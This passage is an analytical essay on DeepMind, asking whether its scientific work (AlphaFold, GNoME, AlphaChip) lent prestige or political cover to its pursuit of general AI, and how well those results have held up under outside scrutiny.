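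The scientific successes could still have affected DeepMind's funding for reasons that had little to do with prestige. Google's executives mostly couldn't judge machine learning papers, but beating Lee Sedol was good evidence that the people they were paying were among the best in the world. A manager who gave DeepMind more money for that reason would have been responding to evidence of its ability, and might have done the same if the match had been played in private.

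Prestige more plausibly explains DeepMind's freedom in how it spent its money than the amount it got. It may have helped Hassabis keep a team working on proteins for years and then give the results away despite objections inside Google. But the team's staff costs were around £8 million a year, so Google could easily afford to indulge him.

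## Whether the science lent respectability to the pursuit of general AI

Critics worry less about what fame gained DeepMind inside Google than about how it influenced outsiders such as voters, journalists, regulators and ministers. They often call that influence "cover", which can mean at least three things. DeepMind might have used its science to hide that it was trying to build AGI. The science might have earned goodwill that made people go easier on DeepMind or Google. Or DeepMind might have openly cited its past discoveries as a reason to build AGI, in which case the question is whether that argument is sound.

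A company can't easily hide a goal from people while also trying to persuade them that it is worthwhile, so critics who allege both need to say whom the company deceived and whom it persuaded.

### Hiding the goal

There is little evidence that DeepMind hid its goal. In August 2010, the year he co-founded the company, Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a public conference in San Francisco, about how neuroscience could help build AGI. Google later billed *The Thinking Game* as a story about AGI. In July 2026, Hassabis wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that he had spent his "whole life working on AGI" and that it was probably only a few years away.

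Someone who heard of DeepMind only through AlphaFold could still have missed all this, but DeepMind isn't to blame if newspapers covered AlphaFold as a story about proteins.

Hassabis is vaguer about the dangers than about the goal. His essay mentions cyberattacks, nuclear and biological threats, and the difficulty of controlling systems that improve themselves. He writes that "even the experts disagree" but doesn't say that some of them think AGI could kill everyone. If this omission is concealment, it doesn't rely on AlphaFold, which the essay never mentions.

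### The glow of the Nobel

The argument about goodwill is more plausible. Olson made it in an October 2024 Bloomberg column about the chemistry prize. Geoffrey Hinton, a former Google researcher, had just shared the physics prize, so Google could claim a connection to two Nobels in one week. Olson thought the prizes would help Google present its services as good for society, as its lawyers were already doing in antitrust cases, and might win it goodwill from regulators and the public.

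She thought the goodwill would be partly undeserved. Google made nearly 80% of its revenue from advertising and was putting adverts into its AI search tool. It had pushed out two leading AI ethics researchers a few years earlier, and information about DeepMind's health and climate work had disappeared from its homepage. She also called the prize for Hassabis "a little premature", because nobody yet knew how much AlphaFold would do for medicine.

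The antitrust cases offer a rough test of her prediction, and they don't support it. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Six weeks after the Nobel announcement, the Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. In April 2025 another judge found that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the online advertising business. Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome that September, but his reasoning relied heavily on new competition from companies like OpenAI, whose ChatGPT seems to have helped Google in court more than AlphaFold did.

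Judges are supposed to ignore this sort of thing, and Olson was also talking about the general public. She predicted more specifically that the prize would increase Hassabis's credibility at Alphabet and perhaps help him become its next chief executive. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that less than two years later he gave up the top job at DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. That is a distinguished position, but it isn't the chief executive job Olson had thought possible.

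The Nobels also prompted critics of Google to speak out. In the Reuters article that week, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, said the committee "doesn't want to miss out on this AI stuff". She thought the work deserved some kind of prize but doubted that it belonged in physics or chemistry. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, complained that much of Big Tech was more interested in "pushing chatbots or putting ads all over the internet" than in the next breakthrough, and called for more public research funding. Reuters discussed the awards alongside the possible break-up of Google, whose search profits had helped it outpace universities in AI research.

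Hinton used his press conference to warn about AI systems "getting out of control and taking over". He had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about such dangers, although he said the company had acted very responsibly. One of the two prizes that supposedly made AI look respectable therefore gave one of AI's best-known critics a much bigger audience.

Neither Olson nor the people who spoke to Reuters estimated how much respectability DeepMind's science lent to its pursuit of AGI. An ordinary poll wouldn't be enough to measure this, because people who like new technology may approve of both AlphaFold and AGI without either opinion causing the other. Researchers would have to tell a random half of their respondents about AlphaFold, tell the other half nothing, and then ask everyone whether companies should build AGI. If 40% of the first group and 30% of the second said yes, hearing about AlphaFold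 would have raised support by ten percentage points. Ministers and regulators might still react differently from the public, so how they have treated DeepMind also matters.

### Patient records at the Royal Free

In September 2015 the Royal Free, an NHS trust that runs hospitals in London, agreed to share patient records with DeepMind. The records were for Streams, an app that warned doctors and nurses when a patient's blood tests suggested a sudden kidney injury. The data covered about 1.6 million patients, many of whom had never had kidney trouble, and included their names. Streams applied a standard NHS formula to the test results and didn't use AI.

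Hodson, who later wrote the *1843* article on DeepMind and Google, revealed the scale of the arrangement in *New Scientist* at the end of April 2016. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, investigated and ruled in July 2017 that the Royal Free had broken data protection law by handing over the records to test the app. The trust hadn't told patients enough about this use of their records, and they wouldn't reasonably have expected it. The regulator fined nobody, but made the trust promise to correct the failings and pay for an independent audit.

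The ruling was against the trust because, legally, the trust controlled the data and DeepMind only processed it on the trust's behalf. But DeepMind accepted some of the blame. It said it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and of the rules on patient data, and had concentrated on what clinicians wanted when it should also have been accountable to patients. It had already appointed a panel of outsiders to review its health work. In November 2018 it announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and it wound up the panel.

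The Royal Free signed the agreement to share the records with DeepMind four months before AlphaGo was announced, so AlphaGo's fame could not have influenced the decision. If a reputation mattered, it was more likely Google's, or the one DeepMind's Atari work had earned among the few people who followed such research.

*New Scientist* published its story about six weeks after the match in Seoul, when DeepMind was more famous than ever, and the regulator still investigated. Fame may have made things worse, since a similar deal with an obscure software supplier would have been a much smaller story. DeepMind said it had underestimated people's fears about a well-known technology company working in health. The case doesn't show whether the regulator would have been gentler if Hassabis had already won his Nobel.

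### What governments did

In December 2025 the British government announced a partnership with Google DeepMind. British scientists would get priority access to its scientific AI tools, and DeepMind would open an automated laboratory in Britain to look for new materials. They would also explore uses of Gemini in schools and government. This looks like just what critics have in mind, because the deal leads with admired science but also promotes Gemini, a general-purpose product.

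However, the government had signed agreements with Anthropic in February and with OpenAI in July of the same year. Neither company had a Nobel Prize or anything like AlphaFold. DeepMind's science clearly affected what its agreement contained, but companies don't seem to have needed such science to get one.

Hassabis's personal standing is a more likely source of respectability for the AGI programme. It predates his Nobel Prize, as he was already advising the British government's Office for AI in 2018, before AlphaFold had won anything. When he called for a new American body to test advanced AI models in July 2026, Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) described him as a scientist who "commands rare respect across AI's warring camps". He had spent months briefing the Trump administration, the heads of other laboratories and European officials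 before he published the plan.

He modelled the proposed body on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. At first, companies with the most capable models would voluntarily submit them up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its maker could sell it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories if the dangers became serious enough.

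Peers, in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among those who praised the plan. Hassabis's reputation may well have helped, since two of Google's main competitors wouldn't normally support a proposal from Google, but they had other reasons to agree with him. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had put forward broadly similar ideas, including independent testing before release. Officials had also become more open to regulation because what new models could do in cyberattacks alarmed them. They had already intervened twice that summer without any settled procedure, and an export-control order had frozen Anthropic's best models overnight, so every large laboratory had an interest in more predictable rules.

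A fair test would compare how the three men's proposals fared, but differences between the proposals make that difficult. Amodei wants an agency that could block unsafe models, like the Federal Aviation Administration, which is more than Hassabis asks for. If politicians preferred Hassabis's plan, the reason could be his Nobel Prize or that he asked for less.

Hassabis's reputation also did not protect the plan from criticism by people who think AI development should stop. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was glad that Hassabis recognised how much was at stake but objected that he had no plan for what to do once a model turned out to be dangerous.

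The body would test Google's models too, so the proposal does not look like an attempt to escape scrutiny. A cynic could reply that Hassabis was offering to help write rules that were coming anyway. The industry would provide most of the money, participation would be voluntary at first, and the body would initially consult the companies when developing its tests. Those are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but they apply equally to a proposal from someone with no scientific reputation.

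One detail suggests that Hassabis thinks of prestige as a way to influence people. He told Axios that companies would want the "frontier" label because it would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have", so he expects firms to accept inspection partly for the status. He also signed the essay "Nobel Laureate", ahead of his job titles. Most laureates would probably do the same, but the signature presumably makes some readers more inclined to trust the plan, even though it isn't evidence that the plan would work.

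### AlphaFold as a reason to build AGI

DeepMind's leaders also openly cite the science as a reason to want AGI built. They argue that AI has already solved a fifty-year-old problem in biology, so a more general AI could solve many more. In his July essay, Hassabis called AGI potentially "the ultimate tool for advancing science and medicine".

One objection is that AlphaFold isn't general, so its success shows that specialised AI can be enormously useful. People who want DeepMind to change course often cite AlphaFold, its most admired work. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns against the race to superintelligence, uses it as an example of the "tool AI" that companies should build instead.

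Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from DeepMind in October 2026. In a letter to colleagues, quoted in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she called the idea that AI would decarbonise electricity grids and protect ecosystems a "fantasy world". She thought such benefits wouldn't come from "*this type* of general purpose AI we are racing to develop", at least not in present-day society. Liguori had spent her time at DeepMind on such a project, using AI to route power through the grid more efficiently.

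The objection gets stronger when risks are counted as well as benefits. The dangers Hassabis wants his standards body to test for, including deception and hacking, come mainly from general-purpose systems that can plan and act. AlphaFold can't deceive anyone or break into a computer. If specialised systems like it offer much of the benefit with little of that danger, AlphaFold is a poor justification for the risk of building general-purpose ones.

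Hassabis has argued in interviews for years that AlphaFold could solve its problem because people had already found the problem, collected the data and decided what counted as success. A great scientist also has to come up with the right question or theory. To test whether an AI could do that, he suggests training it only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did a few years later. No specialised system could attempt this, because nobody could have told it in advance what to look for.

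This is a good argument that AGI could do science that AlphaFold can't. It also fits Hassabis's decision to leave questions like the nature of time alone. But if he is right that inventing theories takes a different kind of ability, AlphaFold's success is very weak evidence about whether AGI would have it. The discoveries that general-purpose models have made themselves are much better evidence.

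AlphaFold does support a more modest argument. It took a small team more than four years to build, and there must be many other scientific problems with suitable data and a clear score that nobody has the staff to work on. A general system that could build specialised programs as well as John Jumper's team did could take on hundreds of these problems at once. AlphaFold shows what each of those programs might be worth. It doesn't settle whether we need AGI to build them or could hire more people instead, which would be slower but might be a good deal safer.

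DeepMind can also say that AlphaFold came out of a laboratory whose purpose was AGI, and might never have existed otherwise. That is a fair defence of having funded the laboratory, but not a reason for it to go on to build AGI, just as the useful by-products of the space race were not a reason to put people on Mars.

### The Pentagon contract

The greatest strain on DeepMind's reputation in 2026 has come from Google's deal to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. The employees who objected were mostly worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and they would have objected even if Gemini were never going to improve. The dispute therefore doesn't test whether AlphaFold made AGI look respectable, but it does offer some evidence of how far a reputation for high-minded science can restrain a company or protect it from objections by its own staff.

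The open letter to Pichai, which Nolan says more than 580 Google employees signed, was only one form of protest. Alex Turner, the safety researcher who resigned in June, details in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) how he tried to stop the deal from inside. Turner guessed that Google wouldn't care if a hundred ordinary engineers left, but might listen to a few scientists it couldn't replace. He concentrated on Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, as had Hassabis, Legg and DeepMind.

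About 250 colleagues joined a petition asking Dean to fight for them. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its court challenge to the Pentagon. According to a newspaper report that Turner quotes, the brief added to some officials' worries that Google might later back out. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight and sent it to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. By Turner's account they never did, and he learned from a chat group in late April that Google had signed.

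Turner doesn't know what Dean or Hassabis said to Pichai in private, and he acknowledges that the contract might have been worse without them. But its terms were weak. Under them, the Pentagon "should not" use the technology for certain purposes, wording that Turner regards as non-binding. Nolan reports that Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind research scientist, called the restrictions "meaningless weasel words" and said he felt "incredibly ashamed" to be associated with the laboratory. If the scientific standing of Google's leading researchers influenced the contract, the effect is hard to see in its terms.

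Google says publicly that it still supports limits. Jenn Crider, a spokeswoman, said in remarks reproduced by traeai that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Hassabis told staff that the company's principles hadn't changed and that it needed to work with democratic governments. Turner correctly points out that Hassabis had co-written the February 2025 post announcing the principles without their bans on weapons and surveillance. Hassabis might mean that the company still weighs benefits against harms, but that is a much weaker commitment than a promise not to build weapons.

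None of these replies relies on AlphaFold or the Nobel. This is slight evidence against the idea that Google maintains its science as a defence against any criticism, although a Nobel for protein structures would have had little relevance to an argument about classified military networks.

The staff who wanted a union had little success with Google either. Their bid would create the first union at a leading AI laboratory, according to Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). Google rejected it about two weeks after the launch, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks Google offered instead went badly. On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. About 1,000 people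 in product-focused jobs would be eligible for membership, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

A union official said management had treated the talks as a "box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had listened to staff who did and didn't want a union, and had acted in good faith throughout. Steinhorn (2026) writes in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially on technology that would let armies automate killing.

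Of these employees, Liguori comes closest to saying that the science served as cover. She joined in 2023 partly because of what she called DeepMind's "aura" as a research-oriented place where she could work near "real scientists". She was put off by Google's military contracts, including Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google has said its work for Israel isn't aimed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks.

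Her team's job was to find beneficial uses for AI. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that a senior manager refused her request to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting. She now describes her work there as "building the nice face of the devil".

That is strong testimony about how the work felt from inside, and she gave it under her own name at some legal risk. It suggests that good works can make employees feel complicit in a company's other business. But she thought her electricity grid project helped Google avoid talking about a cloud contract with Israel, not a plan to build AGI, and she doesn't say that anyone set up the team to do this.

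## Whether the celebrated results hold up

DeepMind's scientific reputation can be useful to Google and still be deserved. The recruits, journalists and ministers who admired the science were right to do so if it is as good as people think, but if DeepMind inflated its results, it misled them all, apart from any question about AGI.

DeepMind's celebrated results vary considerably in how well they hold up, as AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3, GNoME and AlphaChip show. GNoME predicts new crystals, and AlphaChip arranges the components of computer chips. All four results appeared in *Nature*, and scientists outside Google have since examined each of them.

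### AlphaFold 2

DeepMind claims that AlphaFold 2 can often predict a protein's shape about as accurately as a laboratory can measure it. Its win at CASP in 2020 is good evidence for this, because outsiders set the test and marked it.

*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, by the economists Hill and Stein (2026), summarises evidence that AlphaFold 2 doesn't mostly copy similar proteins whose shapes are already known, and that biologists can tell its good predictions from its bad ones. In DeepMind's own tests, the program did nearly as well without any known structures to guide it. It also gives each part of a prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100, and several studies have found that the score tracks accuracy closely on proteins that weren't in its training data.

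The popular claim that AlphaFold solved "the protein folding problem" is an exaggeration. Saplakoglu (2024) explains in *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* that biologists use that phrase for three questions: what shape a chain will take, how its sequence encodes that shape, and how the chain physically gets there. AlphaFold 2 answers only the first. It can't simulate how a protein changes over time or behaves inside a cell, and researchers still struggle to predict how other molecules will bind to a protein that changes shape.

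More than 200,000 papers have used AlphaFold 2 in their methods, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that 20.5% of the experimental structures added to the Protein Data Bank in 2024 came from papers citing AlphaFold 2. The second figure is more persuasive evidence that its predictions are reliable, because researchers who measure protein structures are well placed to notice if it keeps getting them wrong.

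It's less clear how much AlphaFold 2 has sped up research. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who built on it submitted experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than a baseline of ordinary structural biology. Google DeepMind calls the analysis independent, but the company supported the work, according to Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in science*. Despite that support, the study reported some unflattering results. It found that individual researchers published only 2.5% more papers, and Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* describes the impact on applied innovation as "moderate and mixed".

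Hill and Stein found that, across the whole field, scientists were determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before. This is mostly consistent with the 45% figure. Suppose that 20.5 of every 100 new structures come from AlphaFold users, and that the program raised their output by 45%. Without it they would have produced about 14 (20.5 divided by 1.45), and the field would have produced 94 instead of 100. A rise of 7% over several years is easy to miss. The 45% may also be too high, since Hill and Stein cite evidence that the most productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to correct for this by matching researchers with similar earlier careers, which helps but can't rule out the bias.

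AlphaFold's influence is clearer in what biologists choose to study. Hill and Stein used a natural experiment to compare proteins that had a measured structure before 2021 with those that didn't. Only 8% of the 570,000 important proteins in their sample had one, and AlphaFold added far more to what biologists knew about the rest. Basic research on the rest then rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins with known structures. Sun and colleagues found a similar effect among the scientists who measure structures. The share of their work devoted to novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but stopped falling after AlphaFold 2 came out, mainly for proteins whose structures it predicted with confidence.

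One example is the work of Andrea Pauli, a biochemist who studies how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. Her team used AlphaFold's predicted shape of Tmem81, a sperm protein with no previously known role in reproduction, to hypothesise that it joins two other proteins to recognise the egg. The team then confirmed this by experiment.

AlphaFold 2 has had much less effect on medicine. Andrei Lupas, who helped assess it at CASP, said it would change medicine and "change everything". Hill and Stein found no increase over three years in early drug experiments on the newly predicted proteins. Their data are noisy and omit most of drug companies' private work, and drugs take a long time to develop. But anyone who told the public in 2020 that new medicines would arrive soon was wrong.

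### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and potential drugs. DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published it in *Nature* on 8 May 2024, but this time they withheld the code. Other scientists got pseudocode (a written outline of the program's steps) and a website where they could run ten predictions a day. The site accepted only certain small molecules, so nobody outside the companies could check one of the paper's central claims, which concerned how the program handled new drug-like molecules.

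*AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, an open letter to *Nature* by Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, complained that it would take months to turn the AlphaFold 3 pseudocode into a working program. Roland Dunbrack, one of the letter's ten authors, had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for *Nature* and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The letter said the amount of disclosure would have been appropriate for "an announcement on a company website". More than 1,000 scientists signed it, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*.

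*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said that the journal accepts that authors sometimes can't share code openly, and that it weighs many factors, including biosecurity implications. When authors can't share code, the journal asks for alternatives such as pseudocode.

DeepMind gave a different reason, saying that the website struck the right balance between helping researchers and protecting commercial interests, according to *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, a report by *Nature*'s news staff. Isomorphic was using AlphaFold 3 to design drugs, so it had an interest in keeping the program from competitors. Skipper was describing *Nature*'s policy in general and may not have meant that biosecurity decided this case, but if it didn't, the journal made an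 exception to protect a company's business.

DeepMind soon gave way and promised to release the program within six months. It still hadn't done so when the Nobel was announced in October, and an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain contrasted its secrecy with the openness of David Baker, who shared the prize. DeepMind released the code on 11 November, according to *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (Goddard, 2024), a post to a protein-modelling mailing list. Anyone could use the code non-commercially, but only academics could get the trained model, and they had to apply. Other groups have since built their own versions, Scientific American reports, so the field no longer depends on DeepMind's permission.

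The signatories objected that DeepMind had received scientific credit for publishing AlphaFold 3 before other scientists could check it. They never alleged that its results were wrong. The complaint was legitimate, but it isn't evidence that DeepMind exaggerated the results, and the release resolved most of it.

### GNoME

In November 2023 Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, announced that DeepMind's GNoME system had discovered 2.2 million crystals, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be candidates for use in new technology. Google called this "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge", a phrase quoted in 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*

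GNoME proposes crystals, often by swapping elements in known ones, and a standard physics calculation then gives their energy. A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds made from the same atoms has a lower energy. The 2.2 million crystals passed this test against previously known compounds, but only 380,000 still passed when they were also compared with one another. DeepMind's headline number was therefore nearly six times the number it considered stable.

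The calculations themselves hold up fairly well. GNoME's developers repeated some of them with a more advanced method, and about 85% of the crystals they checked stayed stable. Aduru (2026), in *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts*, examined 139,541 of these repeat calculations and found that the two methods disagreed on about 13% of the crystals. The rate ranged from 4% for one group of metal alloys to 31% for one group of oxides. Whether a crystal counts as stable therefore depends partly on the method, and neither method can show that it would form in a furnace.

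In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, two experienced materials chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), examined 250 entries in a public selection of GNoME's crystals, plus ten picked at random from the full list of 384,870. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, believable and useful. All ten random entries had recognisable counterparts among known crystals.

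Their main objection is that GNoME puts some atoms in fixed positions when they would really mix. One of its crystals contains terbium, samarium, selenium and oxygen, with the terbium and samarium atoms in separate places. Those atoms carry the same charge and are nearly the same size, so in a hot furnace they would almost certainly scatter at random over the same places. A chemist who tried to make the crystal would get a minor variation on a known type of compound. The calculation misses this because it is done for absolute zero, where atoms have no tendency to mix.

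Cheetham and Seshadri also counted more than 41,000 entries with highly radioactive elements, about 11% of the list. Some of these elements exist only in minute quantities. They objected to the word "materials", which chemists reserve for compounds that do something useful. They still thought the underlying approach was sound and expected some real novelties among the 384,870 entries. Silicon Republic reported that DeepMind stood by "all claims" in the paper.

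Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals GNoME predicted by the time of the announcement, according to Freethink's *Google AI discovers 2.2 million new materials for a host of technologies*. That shows GNoME can find real compounds, but 736 is under 0.2% of its list of stable crystals. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) lists another seventeen matches with recently made crystals.

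A companion paper, published in *Nature* on the same day and co-written by two of GNoME's developers, seemed to offer stronger support. It reported that a robotic laboratory in Berkeley had tried to make 58 predicted compounds, which its team had cross-checked against DeepMind's data, and had succeeded with 41, all of them new. Other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none were new. In *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They also dropped one compound that had been in the training data and four whose identity was uncertain, leaving 36.

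The best recent test used predictions like GNoME's, taken from three other databases. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 of the predicted compounds by melting the ingredients together. Only three both formed the predicted structure and were entirely new. In ten cases, atoms that should have stayed apart mixed, as Cheetham and Seshadri had warned. Other chemists made 15 of 16 compounds from a single well-understood family, so the success rate depends heavily on which predictions people choose to test.

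If three in 34 of GNoME's stable crystals were real and new, that would still be more than 33,000 compounds. This isn't a reliable estimate, since the 34 weren't a random sample of anything in GNoME, but it shows that DeepMind may have produced something valuable even if the great majority of its list is wrong. However, chemists don't know which entries to try.

GNoME is not unusually bad among computed lists of crystals, which in general stray from what chemists manage to make. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (Nguyen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how many crystals from various sources resembled families that chemists had already made by 2010. The share was 61% for crystals that chemists made later, but only 36% for both a public sample from GNoME and an older database of computed crystals. DeepMind did, however, promote GNoME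 as 800 years' worth of knowledge, a claim nobody had made for the older databases.

### AlphaChip

Google Brain researchers published the work now called AlphaChip in June 2021, when Brain was a separate laboratory from DeepMind. Google gave the work its DeepMind-style name only in 2024, after the two laboratories had merged. The dispute is therefore better evidence of how Google used *Nature* than of anything Hassabis planned in DeepMind's early years.

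A chip contains large blocks, such as memory, and their positions affect its speed, size and power use. AlphaChip places the blocks one at a time, receives a score for the finished layout, and learns with practice to score higher. Its developers reported that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts on every important measure. They also reported that it outperformed simulated annealing, a much older method that makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps the ones that help.

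*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) grew out of a failed attempt to reproduce this result. The group's first study found that a well-built version of simulated annealing did better than the reinforcement learning method, as an unpublished study inside Google had also claimed.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the replication was unfair. They said Cheng and colleagues had skipped the stage in which the program trains on other chip designs before attempting a new one. They compared this to judging AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go. They also objected that the replication used 26 processes to gather experience where the original used 512, stopped training too early, and tested the program on older kinds of chip.

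These were serious objections, so Cheng and colleagues ran the tests again. They used the pre-trained version that Google had released in August 2024, added modern chip designs, raised the number of processes to 256, and doubled the amount of training that Google suggested. Human experts and simulated annealing still did better, with far less computing power. In Google's own code from 2022, they also found a note that a program trained from scratch had matched or beaten the published results. This makes it harder to attribute the poor results entirely to the lack of pre-training.

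Google's strongest evidence is that it uses AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues count 10 of its layouts in one generation of Google's AI chips, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. Google spends billions on these chips and has good reason not to make them worse to defend an old paper. The chip company MediaTek has adapted the method too. But a tool can be good enough to use without being better than simulated annealing, and Google hasn't released everything that outsiders would need to compare the two on its own designs. Goldie and colleagues say that AlphaChip easily beat two leading commercial programs in a blind test in 2020, but licence terms prevent them from publishing the comparison.

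Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Kahng was the senior author of an earlier placement program that AlphaChip had beaten, according to the *Nature* paper. Igor Markov, the most persistent critic, works for a company that sells competing software, and he reviewed the evidence in print without disclosing that he had co-written part of it. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean were defending their own work. On the public evidence, AlphaChip is useful to Google, but the claim that it outperforms both people and older methods hasn't held up in outside testing.

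### Who set the test

AlphaFold 2 has held up best. It is also the only one of the four whose most important test, CASP, was run independently of its developers, which matters because even honest developers can choose a test that favours their work. GNoME's developers counted a crystal as a success if it passed a calculation they ran themselves. Google tested AlphaChip mainly on its own confidential designs.

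GNoME is the clearest case of overstatement, since DeepMind presented a list of calculations as discoveries and has never withdrawn the claim. AlphaChip is probably another, though a comparison on Google's own chips could still vindicate it. AlphaFold 3 was not overstated, and the objection to it was that DeepMind limited access, which made the results hard to check.

The inflated results help critics less than they might hope, because DeepMind was already famous for AlphaGo's public victories and AlphaFold 2 when GNoME appeared in late 2023. That reputation probably made people readier to believe the inflated results, since journalists who had just watched DeepMind transform one science had some reason to expect it to transform another.

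### Whether *Nature* followed its own rules

*Nature* requires authors to make code and data "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications", as quoted by the GGR Newsletter, a student publication. AlphaFold 2 met this standard because DeepMind released the code when the paper came out. GNoME's developers released their list of stable crystals, which allowed Cheetham and Seshadri to criticise it.

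The other two papers didn't meet that standard. AlphaFold 3's readers waited six months for the code. The AlphaChip paper promised its code on reasonable request, and most of it was published seven months later, but Cheng and colleagues say that neither the code nor the data was fully available even in November 2025. Two important parts of the program came in a form that outsiders could run but not read, so they had to work out what those parts did.

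Skipper is right that the policy leaves room for exceptions, but she didn't explain why *Nature* couldn't insist that a reviewer see the code in confidence, which would have done Isomorphic very little harm. The protesters argued that the journal was applying its policies inequitably. They may be right, but to show it they would need a comparable paper from an ordinary university that was refused the same exception, and none of them produced one.

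*Nature* investigated complaints against Google. It attached a warning to the AlphaChip paper in September 2023 and had the paper reviewed a second time. According to Goldie and colleagues, the journal found "little that actually needs correcting", and in September 2024 it published an addendum and removed the warning. It also sent the Berkeley laboratory's new analysis to reviewers before printing the correction. But that correction took more than two years, and newspapers had long since reported the original claim of 41 new compounds.

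Journals have an incentive to be lenient, because famous papers bring them readers and citations. The Fraser Lab, whose head co-wrote the protest letter, responded to *Nature*'s editorial on the affair. The lab rejected the argument that companies would stop publishing if they had to follow the same rules as everyone else, and said that many companies want the journal's "stamp" of approval.

*Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology (ASBMB), suggested that DeepMind could have posted the paper as a preprint until the code was ready. Biologists would have learned just as much about the program on the same day. DeepMind would have given up only the journal's prestige, at least for six months, and it evidently thought that was worth having. Its scientists may have wanted that prestige for their careers as much as the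 company wanted it for its image.

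## Whether science was the purpose or the means

Critics say that DeepMind used science to get what it needed for its AGI programme. The best reply is that Hassabis wanted AGI for the sake of science all along, and that AlphaFold was an early result of that mission. If that is right, the criticism is much weaker. The landmark results may still have brought in recruits and money, but a cancer hospital's cures also bring in donations, and that doesn't mean it treats patients to raise funds.

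The reply applies only to Hassabis, however. Google has funded DeepMind since 2014 and may have had quite different reasons. Evidence about his motives is often not evidence about Google's.

### What Hassabis says he wanted

Hassabis described his purpose in much the same way before and after the Nobel. Before the prize, Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved* reported him saying that the goal was always AI that could tackle important problems in science. In June 2026 he told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business that he had pursued one mission for more than 30 years, and that building AI was his attempt to make "the ultimate tool for science".

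Both statements date from after AlphaFold's success, when it was easy to say "always" in hindsight. The notes of Hassabis's December 2015 meeting with BlackRock are better evidence. According to Dastin's Reuters investigation, they record him describing a mission to solve intelligence first and everything else second. DeepMind had not yet beaten Lee Sedol or started on proteins, so neither success could have shaped his account. He was also there to discuss a trading venture, where he had little reason to play down money unless he meant it. The notes make it likely that he sincerely wanted AGI for some larger purpose, but they don't show that the purpose was science.

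In an April 2026 interview for Cleo Abram's video series Huge Conversations, Demis Hassabis discussed the launch of ChatGPT and said that if he'd had his way he "would have left AI in the lab for longer", done more things like AlphaFold, and maybe cured cancer. Abram had introduced him as someone who sold his company to Google specifically because Google promised to let DeepMind concentrate on scientific research.

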